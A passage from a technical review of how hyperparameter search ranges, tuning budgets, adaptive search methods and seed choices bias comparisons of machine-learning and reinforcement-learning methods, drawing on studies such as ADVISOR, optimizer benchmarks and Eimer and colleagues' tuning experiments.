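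Lourie, He and Cho tested the fit on a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier, using 1,024 random hyperparameter settings for each. The fit matched the best 34% to 57% of trials, depending on the model. When they kept only 48 trials per model, bands that assumed no particular shape became useless after k = 8, while the fitted bands remained informative past k = 48.

They did not test reinforcement learning, where both assumptions could fail. In their image experiment, seed noise was close to normal for all but the worst settings. But in Patterson and colleagues' DQN test, about one run in twenty failed badly, which doesn't fit normal noise. Method B's settings are either good or bad, with no smooth peak. Anyone using the fit for a reinforcement-learning method should first check that it matches the better trials.

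Tuning curves also change with model size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the same fit to language models of several sizes. The share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. A random search therefore needs 28 trials for a 90% chance of finding such a setting for the smaller model, but only 7 for the larger one.

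In the study, good settings became much more common with size in language models that normalise their signals before each processing step, but only slightly more common in models that normalise them afterwards. The second design was also harder to tune at every size, even though it got about four times as many trials at the two smaller sizes. Comparing small models after equal numbers of trials can therefore understate how well a method would perform at full size if it becomes easier to tune as models grow. This is only a possibility for reinforcement learning, where Henderson and colleagues' PPO scores collapsed when the network grew and the other settings stayed the same.

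### The ADVISOR study

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, used best-of-k scores to compare 15 imitation, reinforcement and mixed methods in settings where the teacher knows more than the student. For example, a program that computes shortest paths from the full map can give an agent the right direction at every step, but an agent that sees only its surroundings may be unable to tell why that direction is right. An agent that imitates such a teacher learns to average over the teacher's possible choices, which can amount to acting at random.

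Their method, ADVISOR, mixes imitation and reinforcement learning state by state. It trains an auxiliary policy purely by imitation and measures the distance d between that policy's action probabilities and the teacher's. In each state the imitation loss gets the weight

$$w=e^{-\alpha d}$$

and the reinforcement-learning loss gets 1 − w. Where imitation can reproduce the teacher, the agent imitates. Elsewhere it learns mainly from reward. The hyperparameter α sets how quickly the weight drops as the distance grows.

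The nine tasks in the random-search comparison are small and fast. In Poisoned Doors, the agent chooses among four doors, one of which opens with a ten-digit code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the expert knows which is which. An agent that imitates the expert picks among those three at random, for an average reward of −0.67. The other eight tasks are grid mazes with either lava, which ends the episode on contact, or harmless walls. Each kind has four versions. One is plain, one has an expert that acts randomly near the goal, and two are dark until the agent uses a light switch, which the expert never does. The light then stays on in one dark version and lasts a single step in the other.

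Weihs and colleagues drew 50 random settings for each method on each task, which came to 750 training runs per task. They used the unbiased estimator for k up to 45. These are the estimated best-of-10 scores, with 1 the maximum in the mazes:

| Method | Doors | Lava: plain | Wall: plain | Lava: bad expert | Wall: bad expert | Lava: one-step light | Wall: one-step light | Lava: lasting light | Wall: lasting light |
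|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Cloning, agent acts | −0.60 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| DAgger | −0.59 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Cloning, expert acts | −0.62 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cloning (agent acts) with PPO | −0.59 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
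| Cloning (agent acts), then PPO | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| DAgger, then PPO | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Cloning (expert acts), then PPO | −0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Cloning from recordings | −0.62 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Cloning from recordings, with PPO | −0.64 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
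| GAIL | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| ADVISOR | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Cloning (expert acts), then ADVISOR | −0.13 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| DAgger, then ADVISOR | −0.10 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| ADVISOR from recordings, with PPO | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

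"Agent acts" means that the agent's own actions move it during training, and "expert acts" means that the expert's actions do. DAgger gradually shifts from the expert's actions to the agent's. GAIL is the standard adversarial imitation method.

The paper's main results table is much shorter, with one row for each of five families, and gives the score of the family's best member on each task. Its ADVISOR row comes first or ties for first on all nine tasks, but no single method does. Six of the nine scores come from plain ADVISOR and three from the version that learns from recordings. In the plain mazes, plain ADVISOR scores only 0.18 with lava and 0.41 with walls, while simple cloning with the expert acting scores 0.88 and 0.96. The recordings version matches the best methods there but scores almost nothing in the dark lava mazes. To get the scores in the ADVISOR row, a user would have to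 know in advance which version suits the task, or run searches for all four versions.

ADVISOR has four versions, which gives it more chances to score well than PPO, which has one, but no more than the family that combines imitation with PPO, which also has four. Plain ADVISOR beats all eleven rival methods on seven of the nine tasks. Weihs and colleagues designed some of these tasks to show the problem that ADVISOR solves, so the seven wins are good evidence that it works when the teacher has information the student lacks, but weaker evidence about imitation tasks in general.

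The ADVISOR paper plots the best-of-k curves, but its text mentions no crossings and says only that ADVISOR needs relatively few trials to find a good setting. For the lava maze with the lasting light, the table rules out a crossing between ADVISOR and the other 14 methods. A single perfect trial among 50 would appear in one-fifth of all draws of ten, raising a method's best-of-10 score to 0.2. The other 14 methods score 0.00, so none of their trials can have scored above about 0.025, and their estimated curves stay below that for every k. ADVISOR's average over single trials must be at least a tenth of its best-of-10 score, or about 0.08, because the best of ten non-negative scores cannot exceed their sum. Its curve therefore starts above the others and stays there, since best-of-k scores cannot fall as k grows. The same reasoning rules out a crossing in the maze with the one-step light.

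Fifty trials still leave room for error. If all 50 trials of a method fail, its true success rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten new trials would include at least one success 45% of the time. ADVISOR's 0.80 is high enough that this uncertainty matters little. Its lead in the wall maze with the bad expert, 0.31 against 0.18 for the best rival, is less secure, because one more lucky trial for that rival could nearly close the gap.

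Weihs and colleagues tuned ADVISOR's extra hyperparameter, α, within the same 50 trials. For each ADVISOR setting, they drew α at random from 4, 8, 16 and 32. They also drew the learning rate at random and, for methods with two training phases, the point at which to switch phases. For PPO, they searched only the learning rate. This is a fair way to account for a new method's added complexity, although ADVISOR's inventors chose all four values of α themselves. Each setting ran once with its own seed, so the best-of-10 scores reflect some luck with seeds as well as good settings. GAIL was unstable without a long warm-up, so it got more expert data and more training than the other methods, but it still did poorly.

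The paper also covers three larger tasks, two of them in realistic 3D buildings, where training one model could take a week on a graphics processor. Weihs and colleagues took most settings from earlier work and chose ADVISOR's own hyperparameters by hand, guided by their experience on the small tasks. They set α to 10, 20 and 0.01, although 0.01 was far outside the range they had searched. They set a second hyperparameter, β, to 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and changing it to 0 on one of the building tasks made almost no difference. When the goal was a given location, ADVISOR reached 88.2% success and PPO 79.0%. When the goal was a type of object, ADVISOR led by 22.7% to 11.1% after a tenth of the training, but PPO finished ahead by 31.6% to 29.9%. These results compare a hand-picked setting of ADVISOR with inherited settings of the other methods, with no hyperparameter search for any of them on these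 tasks.

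## Setting the ranges that settings are drawn from

*Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) advises researchers to give every method in a comparison the same tuning budget. The advice is sound, but following it doesn't make a comparison equal. The best-of-k score depends on F, the distribution of scores from random settings, and F depends on the ranges those settings are drawn from as well as on the method.

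Suppose that the learning rate is the only hyperparameter that matters for method B, and that B scores 95 when it is between 0.001 and 0.002 and 20 otherwise. One group draws the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a log scale, so that each power of ten is equally likely. This range spans three powers of ten and the good region covers 0.3 of one, which gives the one-in-ten chance used so far. A second group, less sure where to look, draws from 0.000001 to 1. This range is twice as wide on the log scale, so the chance of landing in the good region falls to 5%. If p is the chance that a single trial lands there, B's expected best score after k trials is 95 − 75(1 − p)ᵏ.

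| B's range | Chance of a hit | B after 10 trials | B after 20 trials | Trial at which B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as wide | 20% | 86.9 | 94.1 | 7 |
| Original | 10% | 68.8 | 85.9 | 15 |
| Twice as wide | 5% | 50.1 | 68.1 | 31 |

Method A scores 78.2 after 10 trials and 79.0 after 20. When both groups run 20 trials per method, the first finds B ahead by 7 points and the second finds A ahead by 11.

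Wide ranges hurt sensitive methods like B but barely affect methods like A, which work almost anywhere in the range. A range can also be too narrow. If the first group had stopped at 0.0009, it would have missed B's good region no matter how many trials it ran.

### Uniform and log-uniform draws

Two groups with the same range can still draw from it differently, and uniform draws favour methods that work near the top of a wide range. If the first group drew B's learning rate uniformly between 0.0001 and 0.1, 90% of its draws would be above 0.01 and only 1% would land in the good region, so B's expected score after 20 trials would drop from 86 to 34. A method that needed a learning rate between 0.05 and 0.1 would benefit, because half of the uniform draws would land there, compared with a tenth of log-uniform draws.

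Researchers usually draw learning rates log-uniformly, since doubling a small rate tends to matter about as much as doubling a large one. For hyperparameters close to 1, such as the discount factor, the important quantity is the distance from 1. Uniform draws between 0 and 0.999 exceed 0.99 less than 1% of the time, but if the researcher draws the distance from 1 on a log scale, a third of the values exceed 0.99. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) used this approach in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* for momentum, which sets how much of the previous update carries over to the next.

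Reinforcement-learning research uses both log-uniform and uniform sampling. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) drew learning rates log-uniformly but most other hyperparameters uniformly. One of the uniformly drawn hyperparameters was a threshold between 100 and 5,000, so about 82% of its draws would exceed 1,000.

### Where the ranges come from

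Many researchers centre their ranges on published default values. This helps methods whose defaults already suit the benchmark, as is often the case for established baselines, and hurts methods whose defaults come from a different kind of task. Wide ranges that assume little about the right values remove this advantage, but they favour methods whose performance depends little on their hyperparameter settings.

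Using the same ranges for every method favours the method the ranges were first written for, because it assumes that hyperparameters with the same name should have similar values. Choi and colleagues point out that this is often false. Two optimizers may both have a momentum hyperparameter, but one may tolerate larger values. In less closely related methods, the same name can refer to quantities in different units. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the best weight decay, which shrinks the network's weights a little at each step, was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion. A shared range of 0.01 to 0.3 would include AdamW's best value but not Lion's.

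Method-specific ranges avoid this problem but favour the method that the researchers know best. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) used the same learning-rate range for SAC and PPO on a cart-pole task, but on a quadrotor task SAC's range went up to 0.003 and PPO's only to 0.001. If the rates were drawn independently from log-uniform distributions, about a fifth of SAC's trials would use a rate above PPO's limit. The difference may well be justified, but readers need to know about it.

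Earlier trials can also narrow a range without appearing in the trial count. *NASimJax* (2026), a study of simulated attacks on computer networks, gave every algorithm at least 275 trials. The researchers tuned PPO first and used the results, along with the inventors' original papers, to narrow the ranges for a family of methods that choose which training levels to replay. This gave those methods a head start that their trial counts don't include. In the running example, halving B's range moves the crossing from 15 trials to 7, but the count leaves out any work done to halve it. Choi and colleagues, who chose their own ranges after preliminary searches, concede that this effort is hard to quantify.

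How much prior knowledge the ranges should reflect depends on the user. Choi and colleagues set ranges by hand for each optimizer and problem, which is closer to what an expert would do on a familiar task. *Descending through a Crowded Valley* (2020) instead looked for optimizers that do well when nobody knows which values suit the problem, which is closer to a newcomer's situation.

### Extra hyperparameters, and random against grid search

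Methods rarely have the same number of hyperparameters. With random search, an extra hyperparameter lowers a method's chance of a hit only if it affects the score. Suppose a variant of B adds a second hyperparameter, and only half of its range works. The chance of a hit falls from 10% to 5%, as it would if B's first range had doubled. If the second hyperparameter doesn't affect the score, the chance stays at 10%.

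*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a formula for a simple case. If a good setting needs each of m important hyperparameters to lie in the right half of its range, a random trial succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵐ, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes

$$K \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-2^{-m})}$$

trials. That is 11 trials for two important hyperparameters and 47 for four, however many unimportant ones there are.

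An equal number of trials therefore favours methods with few important hyperparameters. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* drew 15 settings per search, although some searches covered two hyperparameters and one covered four. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no tuning beyond that of its underlying offline reinforcement-learning algorithm, which is a real advantage in a short search. Researchers can also give their own method this advantage artificially, by fixing a new hyperparameter at a value they found earlier instead of searching over it.

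Grid search uses trials to vary every hyperparameter, whether or not it matters. Bergstra and Bengio (2012) based their case for random search on this problem in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*. A grid of nine trials over two hyperparameters tries only three values of each. If only one hyperparameter matters, the grid tests each of that hyperparameter's three values three times, while nine random trials test nine different values of it.

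Suppose the good values fill a tenth of the important hyperparameter's range, at an unknown position. A nine-trial grid over this hyperparameter and an unimportant one tests three evenly spaced values of each, so it has a 33% chance of including a good value of the important one. Nine random trials have a 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61% chance. Adding three more unimportant hyperparameters increases the grid to 3⁵ = 243 trials without improving its chance, because it still tests only three values of the important one. Nine random trials still have a 61% chance. Grid search does better than random search when there is only one hyperparameter, because nine evenly spaced values have a 90% chance of including a good one.

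Researchers could build a suitable grid if they knew in advance which hyperparameters mattered. Bergstra and Bengio trained small neural networks on eight image-classification datasets and found that between one and four of seven hyperparameters mattered on each. The learning rate always mattered, but the others that mattered differed between datasets. Random searches of eight trials matched or beat grid searches that had averaged 100 trials.

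They also widened the search space by adding optional ways of preprocessing the images, many of which hurt performance. Random search then needed 32 trials rather than 8 to beat the grid consistently, but with 64 or more trials it found better settings than the smaller space contained. A wide search space can therefore make a method look worse when few trials are run and better when many are.

### Optimizer rankings that changed with the search space

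The clearest early evidence that ranges can reverse a ranking comes from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Researchers there were comparing optimizers, including the popular Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and updates the weight by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

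Adam's inventors included ε only to prevent division by zero, and most users leave it at 10⁻⁸. But when ε is much larger than √v, the update is close to (α/ε)m, which is the older momentum method with learning rate α/ε. With ideal settings, Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, yet two well-known comparisons had found cases where it did worse.

Choi and colleagues reproduced parts of two earlier optimizer comparisons. In the first, from 2017, only the learning rate and its schedule were tuned, and Adam had higher test error than the simpler optimizers on an image-classification task. When Choi and colleagues also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. In the second, from 2019, only the learning rate was tuned. When they reproduced it with that search space, Adam did worse than momentum on another image task, and plain gradient descent slightly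 beat both on a language model trained on *War and Peace*. After they tuned all the hyperparameters, Adam came first, momentum second and gradient descent last.

"On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning" concluded that the search space "may be the single most important factor explaining the rankings" in recent comparisons. The best values of the optimizer setting ε spanned ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. One winning value was 9,475, which a search range centred on the default would have missed.

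Such values are hard to find by drawing α and ε separately, because a larger ε generally needs a larger α. Choi and colleagues therefore drew ε and the ratio α/ε. Suppose α and ε each range over ten powers of ten, and only ratios within one power of ten work. Then about a tenth of separate draws succeed, compared with a third if the researcher draws the ratio directly from three powers of ten that include the working range.

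These experiments did not include reinforcement learning, but the same optimizers train its networks. Choi and colleagues note that Rainbow's inventors set the optimizer's ε to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 15,000 times the usual default. Castro reports that switching DQN's optimizer from RMSProp to Adam improved it significantly. A comparison that keeps the optimizer and its ε fixed therefore excludes settings that might change the result.

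*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) treated the search space as part of the algorithm's definition. It tested optimizers on eight tasks, repeating each 20-trial search five times. Optimizers were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for reaching a target error nearly as fast as the fastest competitor.

| Search space | AdamW | NadamW | Nesterov | Heavy Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
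| Momentum fixed at 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Momentum tuned | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| List of 20 proven settings | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

NadamW, a variant of AdamW, ties with AdamW when momentum is fixed and clearly beats it when momentum is tuned. Nesterov and Heavy Ball, two versions of the momentum method, score zero when settings are drawn from ranges, because the settings that work well differ so much between tasks that the ranges had to be very wide. Their scores rise when the trials come from a list of settings that had worked before. But the researchers built each list from 200 earlier trials on the same eight tasks, so the last row shows how much a well-designed search space can help rather than what 20 trials would achieve on a new task.

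The problem persists nearly a decade after the 2017 comparison. Inventors of new optimizers for language models have often claimed that their optimizers train up to twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double its training speed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast, and the advantage shrank to 1.1 times as fast for their largest models.

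Another large study from 2025 placed two variants of AdamW above Muon, which was one of the fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of data in each update. They also found that learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008 worked best for their 520-million-parameter models. The other study had used 0.001 to 0.002 for its larger models, based on rates carried over from smaller ones.

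Unequal treatment can also hurt the new optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) notes that copying AdamW's settings to it can make it look worse than it is. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) distinguishes a method's best result after a comparable search from its result with hyperparameters transferred by a published rule. The second result depends on the quality of both the rule and the method.

### Cooper and colleagues' defence

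Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, asked when a reader can trust a conclusion drawn from a search. They repeated the 2017 image experiment with two grids. Adam did worse than the simpler optimizers when its ε was left at the default, but all the optimizers performed about equally well when the grid included ε. As Jordan and colleagues had warned, the confidence intervals did not reflect the choice of search.

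To formalise the problem, they imagine a demon that wants to mislead the reader. The demon can run searches with any ranges and seeds it likes, and can discard results, within a time limit t. A procedure is deceptive if the demon could use it to make the reader believe a claim p and could also use it to make the reader believe the opposite. In their notation, a safe procedure satisfies

$$\neg(\Diamond_t \mathcal{B}p \wedge \Diamond_t \mathcal{B}\neg p)$$

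where 𝓑p means that the reader concludes p, and ◇ₜ that the demon can bring this about within time t. A sceptical reader can always meet this condition by accepting p only when the evidence supports it and the demon could not have produced evidence for the opposite. The difficulty is knowing what the demon could have produced.

For random search they propose a practical version. The researcher runs K × R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and accepts a conclusion only if every group supports it. They prove that this is safe if

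$$R \ge \sqrt{t\,e^{\gamma K}/K}$$

where no two allowed sampling distributions differ by more than a factor of e^γ in the probability they give to any region.

The guarantee is of limited use for choosing ranges. A range that excludes a value gives that value probability zero, so its distribution differs by an infinite factor from that of a wider range that includes the value. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the running example, in which one group's range is twice as wide as the other's. Even where the theorem applies, it can require a very large number of trials. With groups of 20 trials, distributions that differ by at most a factor of two, and a demon that can run 200 trials, the researcher would need about 65,000.

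Their experiment used a looser rule. They first shifted Adam's range for ε until performance began to degrade, then ran 200 random trials of each optimizer. They drew 11 results at random, took the majority conclusion, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 79% of the repetitions, plain gradient descent did not outperform Adam. A reader who requires 75% agreement would accept that conclusion, but an 80% requirement would leave the comparison undecided. Momentum did not outperform Adam in 83% of the repetitions.

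This rule shows how often other draws from the same ranges would support a claim, but not whether draws from other ranges would. The first step guards against conclusions that depend on the choice of ranges. In it, each range is extended until it includes values at which performance starts to fall, a practice Cooper and colleagues recommend generally. They add that what counts as a reasonable range ultimately depends on what the research community accepts. Cooper's dissertation, *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), repeats this view.

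### Checking a range

A researcher can test whether a range is too narrow by looking at where the best settings fall. If the best settings cluster at one end of the range, better values may lie beyond that end. Choi and colleagues checked that the best values were away from the edges in all their experiments, and reran some searches whose ranges they had chosen badly.

If ten hyperparameters are drawn independently, 65% of random settings will have at least one value in the outermost 5% at either end of its range, just by chance. It is therefore more useful to compare how often values fall near an edge in the best trials and in all trials, as in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*. This check cannot detect a range that is much too wide, or a separate good region far outside the range. It also misses hyperparameters that the researcher never varied. The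 2017 comparison could have passed it, because an ε fixed at its default has no range to check.

A second check is whether the ranking changes when the ranges do. After a random search, narrowing a range requires no new trials, because the trials that fall inside the narrower range are themselves a random sample from it. The researcher can discard the rest and recalculate the best-of-k scores. With 100 trials of B, halving the range leaves about 50, of which about 10 are good. This doesn't work after an adaptive search, which concentrates its trials where earlier ones did well. The researcher should fix the narrower ranges before looking at the results and use the same rule for every method, because trimming around the best trials would make any method look easy to tune.

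Widening a range requires new trials only in the added part. If the range doubles, half of all draws would fall in the old part, so the 100 existing trials can be combined with 100 new ones from the added part.

In the running example, whether B's range is halved, unchanged or doubled, A leads in searches of up to 6 trials and B leads in searches of 31 or more. In searches of 7 to 30 trials, the winner depends on B's range.

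## Running the search and re-testing the winning setting

After fixing the ranges, a researcher has to decide how to choose the settings to try. Random search chooses them without using any results, so all the trials can run at the same time. Adaptive search uses the results of earlier trials to choose later settings. Hand tuning is adaptive search done by a person. With any of these methods, the winning setting's score in the search usually overestimates how well that setting performs.

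### The tree-structured Parzen estimator

The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) is a common form of adaptive search, available in popular tuning packages such as Optuna. It tries new settings where good results have been relatively frequent. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, describes the steps:

1. Run some start-up trials with random settings.
2. Sort all trials so far by score. Put a small share of them, such as the top 15%, in a better group and the rest in a worse group.
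3. Estimate how densely each group covers the search space, by placing a small bell curve on each of its settings and adding one very broad curve.
4. Draw a batch of candidate settings from the better group's density, and keep the candidate with the highest ratio of better density to worse density.
5. Run a trial with that setting, add the result and go back to step 2.

Suppose two of method B's 20 start-up trials score 95. The better group contains these two and one trial that scored 20, and the other 17 trials form the worse group. To keep the arithmetic simple, divide the learning-rate range into ten equal parts instead of using bell curves, and count the broad curve as one extra trial in each group, spread evenly over all ten parts. The part containing both good settings then has a share of 2.1/4 in the better group and 0.1/18 in the worse group, a ratio of 94.5. A part that no trial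 has reached has a ratio of 4.5, so the 21st trial will almost certainly go to the part with the good settings.

This doesn't improve B's best score, which is already 95. Before the first hit, every trial of B scores 20, so TPE has no information about where the good region is. TPE helps most when scores rise gradually towards the best setting, because even a mediocre result then shows which direction to search. Giving two methods the same number of TPE trials therefore favours the one whose scores change smoothly.

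TPE has its own hyperparameters. On a standard test function, Watanabe found that the search reached the best region after about 100 trials with one rule for setting the size of the better group, and after about 500 with another. TPE tends to search close to its earlier successes, and making the better group large can strengthen this tendency.

### Population-based training

Most searches keep a setting fixed for a whole training run. Population-based training (PBT) changes it along the way. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced the procedure and used it to improve agents for Atari games, 3D mazes and StarCraft II:

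1. Start a group of agents in parallel, each with its own random setting.
2. Train them for a while, then score each one.
3. Replace low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones, including both the network weights and the hyperparameters.
4. Change the copied hyperparameters at random, for example by raising or lowering each one slightly.
5. Continue training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends.

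PBT with 16 agents uses about as much computing as 16 ordinary trials but finishes in the time of one. It produces a schedule of hyperparameter values, which can do better than any fixed setting. However, *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that PBT keeps whichever agents are currently ahead, which can hurt later performance. Good hand-made schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training, but PBT may abandon a high rate because a lower one gives better scores sooner.

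A winning PBT schedule is also harder to re-test than a fixed setting. PBT changed the hyperparameters in response to how particular agents were progressing, and a new run with a different seed may need those changes at other times.

### Why best-of-k curves need random search

For any search, the probability that all of the first k scores are x or less is

$$P(X_1\le x)\,P(X_2\le x\mid X_1\le x)\cdots P(X_k\le x\mid X_1,\dots,X_{k-1}\le x)$$

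In random search, every factor equals F(x), so the product is F(x)ᵏ. In adaptive search, each factor depends on what the search does after a run of poor results, which cannot be determined from a single distribution of scores. So neither the estimator of Dodge, Card and colleagues nor the unbiased alternative applies to adaptive search. Lourie, He and Cho note that a tuning curve generally depends on the search algorithm as well as on the method and the search space.

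Ignoring this can cause a large error. Suppose a TPE search of method B runs 20 start-up trials, of which 2 are good, and then 80 more, of which 70 are good, so 72 of the 100 trials score 95. Either formula would give an expected score of 74 for a single trial, but the true figure for a random setting is 27.5.

The start-up trials are random draws, so a researcher can still build a valid curve from those alone, but learning how the whole adaptive search performs requires repeating it. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) did this for supervised learning, running random search, a randomised grid and a model-based search 20 times each and changing only the search's own seed. The results suggested that longer searches of similar spaces would not make the outcome less variable. Reinforcement-learning researchers rarely have the compute to repeat a search 20 times, which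 is a good reason to prefer random search when comparing methods at several budgets.

### Hand tuning and inherited defaults

A person who knows a method well can tune it in very few trials, for example by seeing from a learning curve that the learning rate is too high. Researchers know their own method better than the baseline, which can bias the comparison. To offset this, Patterson and colleagues suggest testing on environments where the baseline's inventors showed that it works well, since they presumably tuned it thoroughly there. They also suggest handicapping the new method, for instance with a smaller network. If it still wins, the result is more convincing.

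Default settings are the product of earlier trials. The published settings of IDAAC, a method for procedurally generated games, came from a grid search of 810 runs. A researcher who gives a new method 16 trials and runs IDAAC with its published settings is comparing methods with very different search budgets, even if they describe the baseline as untuned. In the running example, a good inherited default gives method B a score of 95 on the first trial. Without that default, a researcher would need 29 random trials for a 95% chance of matching that score.

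The same default may do badly on a different environment, as DQN's did on Lunar Lander. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* recommends choosing a search space that contains the existing defaults. Also running the default as one of the trials ensures that tuning cannot lower the baseline's tuning score.

### Eimer and colleagues' comparison of search procedures

Eimer and colleagues wanted to know whether automated search could replace the grid searches and hand tuning common in reinforcement learning. They began with small experiments with PPO, DQN and SAC on Acrobot, Pendulum, two grid worlds and three simulated walking robots. When they changed one hyperparameter at a time, the worst value scored within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. Average scores mostly changed gradually from one value to the next, which should make automated search easier,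 but individual seeds were much less predictable.

They then compared random search with two adaptive procedures, DEHB and PB2, allowing each the equivalent of ten full training runs. Like Hyperband, DEHB first tries many settings on short runs, but it also creates new settings by combining earlier ones. PB2 is a version of PBT that uses a statistical model to propose new values, so it can work with as few as four agents, whereas the original PBT needed 64 or more. The largest search spaces had 7 hyperparameters for SAC and 11 for PPO.

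The researchers scored each winning setting on the seeds used in the search (tuning seeds) and again on new seeds (test seeds). These are the average results for PPO on Acrobot and SAC on Pendulum when the search used one tuning seed. Lower is better.

| Search | Acrobot, tuning seed | Acrobot, test seeds | Pendulum, tuning seed | Pendulum, test seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 71 | 341 | 112 | 151 |
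| PB2 | 305 | 354 | 78 | 841 |
| Random search | 78 | 137 | 89 | 168 |

On Pendulum, the order of the three procedures reverses between the tuning seed and the test seeds, so a paper that reported only tuning scores would have recommended PB2, which came last on the test seeds. On Acrobot, DEHB wins on the tuning seed, but random search does much better on the test seeds. The test order is uncertain too, because results varied widely between repetitions. PB2's score of 841, for example, has a standard deviation of 580.

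More tuning seeds did not consistently help. Random search on Pendulum scored 168 on test seeds after tuning on one seed, 159 after three, 398 after five and 150 after ten. Eimer and colleagues conclude that performance tends to get worse beyond three tuning seeds, but their checklist recommends at least five. Each score comes from five searches, and the 398 has a standard deviation of 486, so the data are not enough to determine how many tuning seeds work best.

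Their main experiment used larger tasks and compared automated search with published settings. They tuned PPO on three walking robots in the Brax simulator and IDAAC on three games from the Procgen suite. One of the three researchers had helped invent IDAAC. They limited each procedure to 16 or 64 runs. They repeated each search three times, scored settings on five tuning seeds, and tested the winners on ten new seeds. The table gives average test scores; higher is better.

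| Settings from | Ant | Halfcheetah | Humanoid | Bigfish | Climber | Plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published values | 3448 | 6904 | 3235 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| DEHB, 16 runs | 4288 | 4928 | 3167 | 11.9 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| DEHB, 64 runs | 4696 | 8039 | 5205 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| Random search, 16 runs | 5165 | 3646 | 753 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Random search, 64 runs | 669 | 950 | 325 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

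DEHB matched or beat the published settings with 64 runs, less than a twelfth of IDAAC's 810. If each of those 64 runs means training one setting on all five tuning seeds, DEHB used up to 320 training runs, which is still only about 40% of 810. The saving on the robot tasks is unknown because nobody had reported how the published PPO settings were chosen.

The Procgen results are stronger evidence that DEHB matches grid search than that it beats it. DEHB had an average rank of 1.0 against 1.3 for the published settings, but the published settings had higher average scores on two of the three games. Procedures count as tied if they score within one standard deviation of the best. On Bigfish, the published settings scored 6.8, just below the cut-off of 6.9. If they had reached it, both would have had an average rank of 1.0.

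The largest gap between tuning and test seeds on Procgen also came from Bigfish. With 16 runs, PB2 scored 26.1 on its tuning seeds and 3.4 on the test seeds, a nearly eightfold drop. Its tuning score was almost four times that of the published settings, but its test score was half theirs. With 64 runs, PB2's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1. Random search with 64 runs dropped even more sharply on Halfcheetah, from 7,891 to 950, while DEHB, which had scored about the same on the tuning seeds, fell only from 8,202 to 8,039.

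Some scores rose instead when re-tested, such as that of DEHB's 16-run winners on Bigfish, which went from 7.3 to 11.9. Lucky tuning seeds cannot explain a rise, so averages over three repetitions are evidently still very noisy. The study gives strong evidence that tuning scores can be badly wrong, but weaker evidence about which search procedure is best.

### Later comparisons

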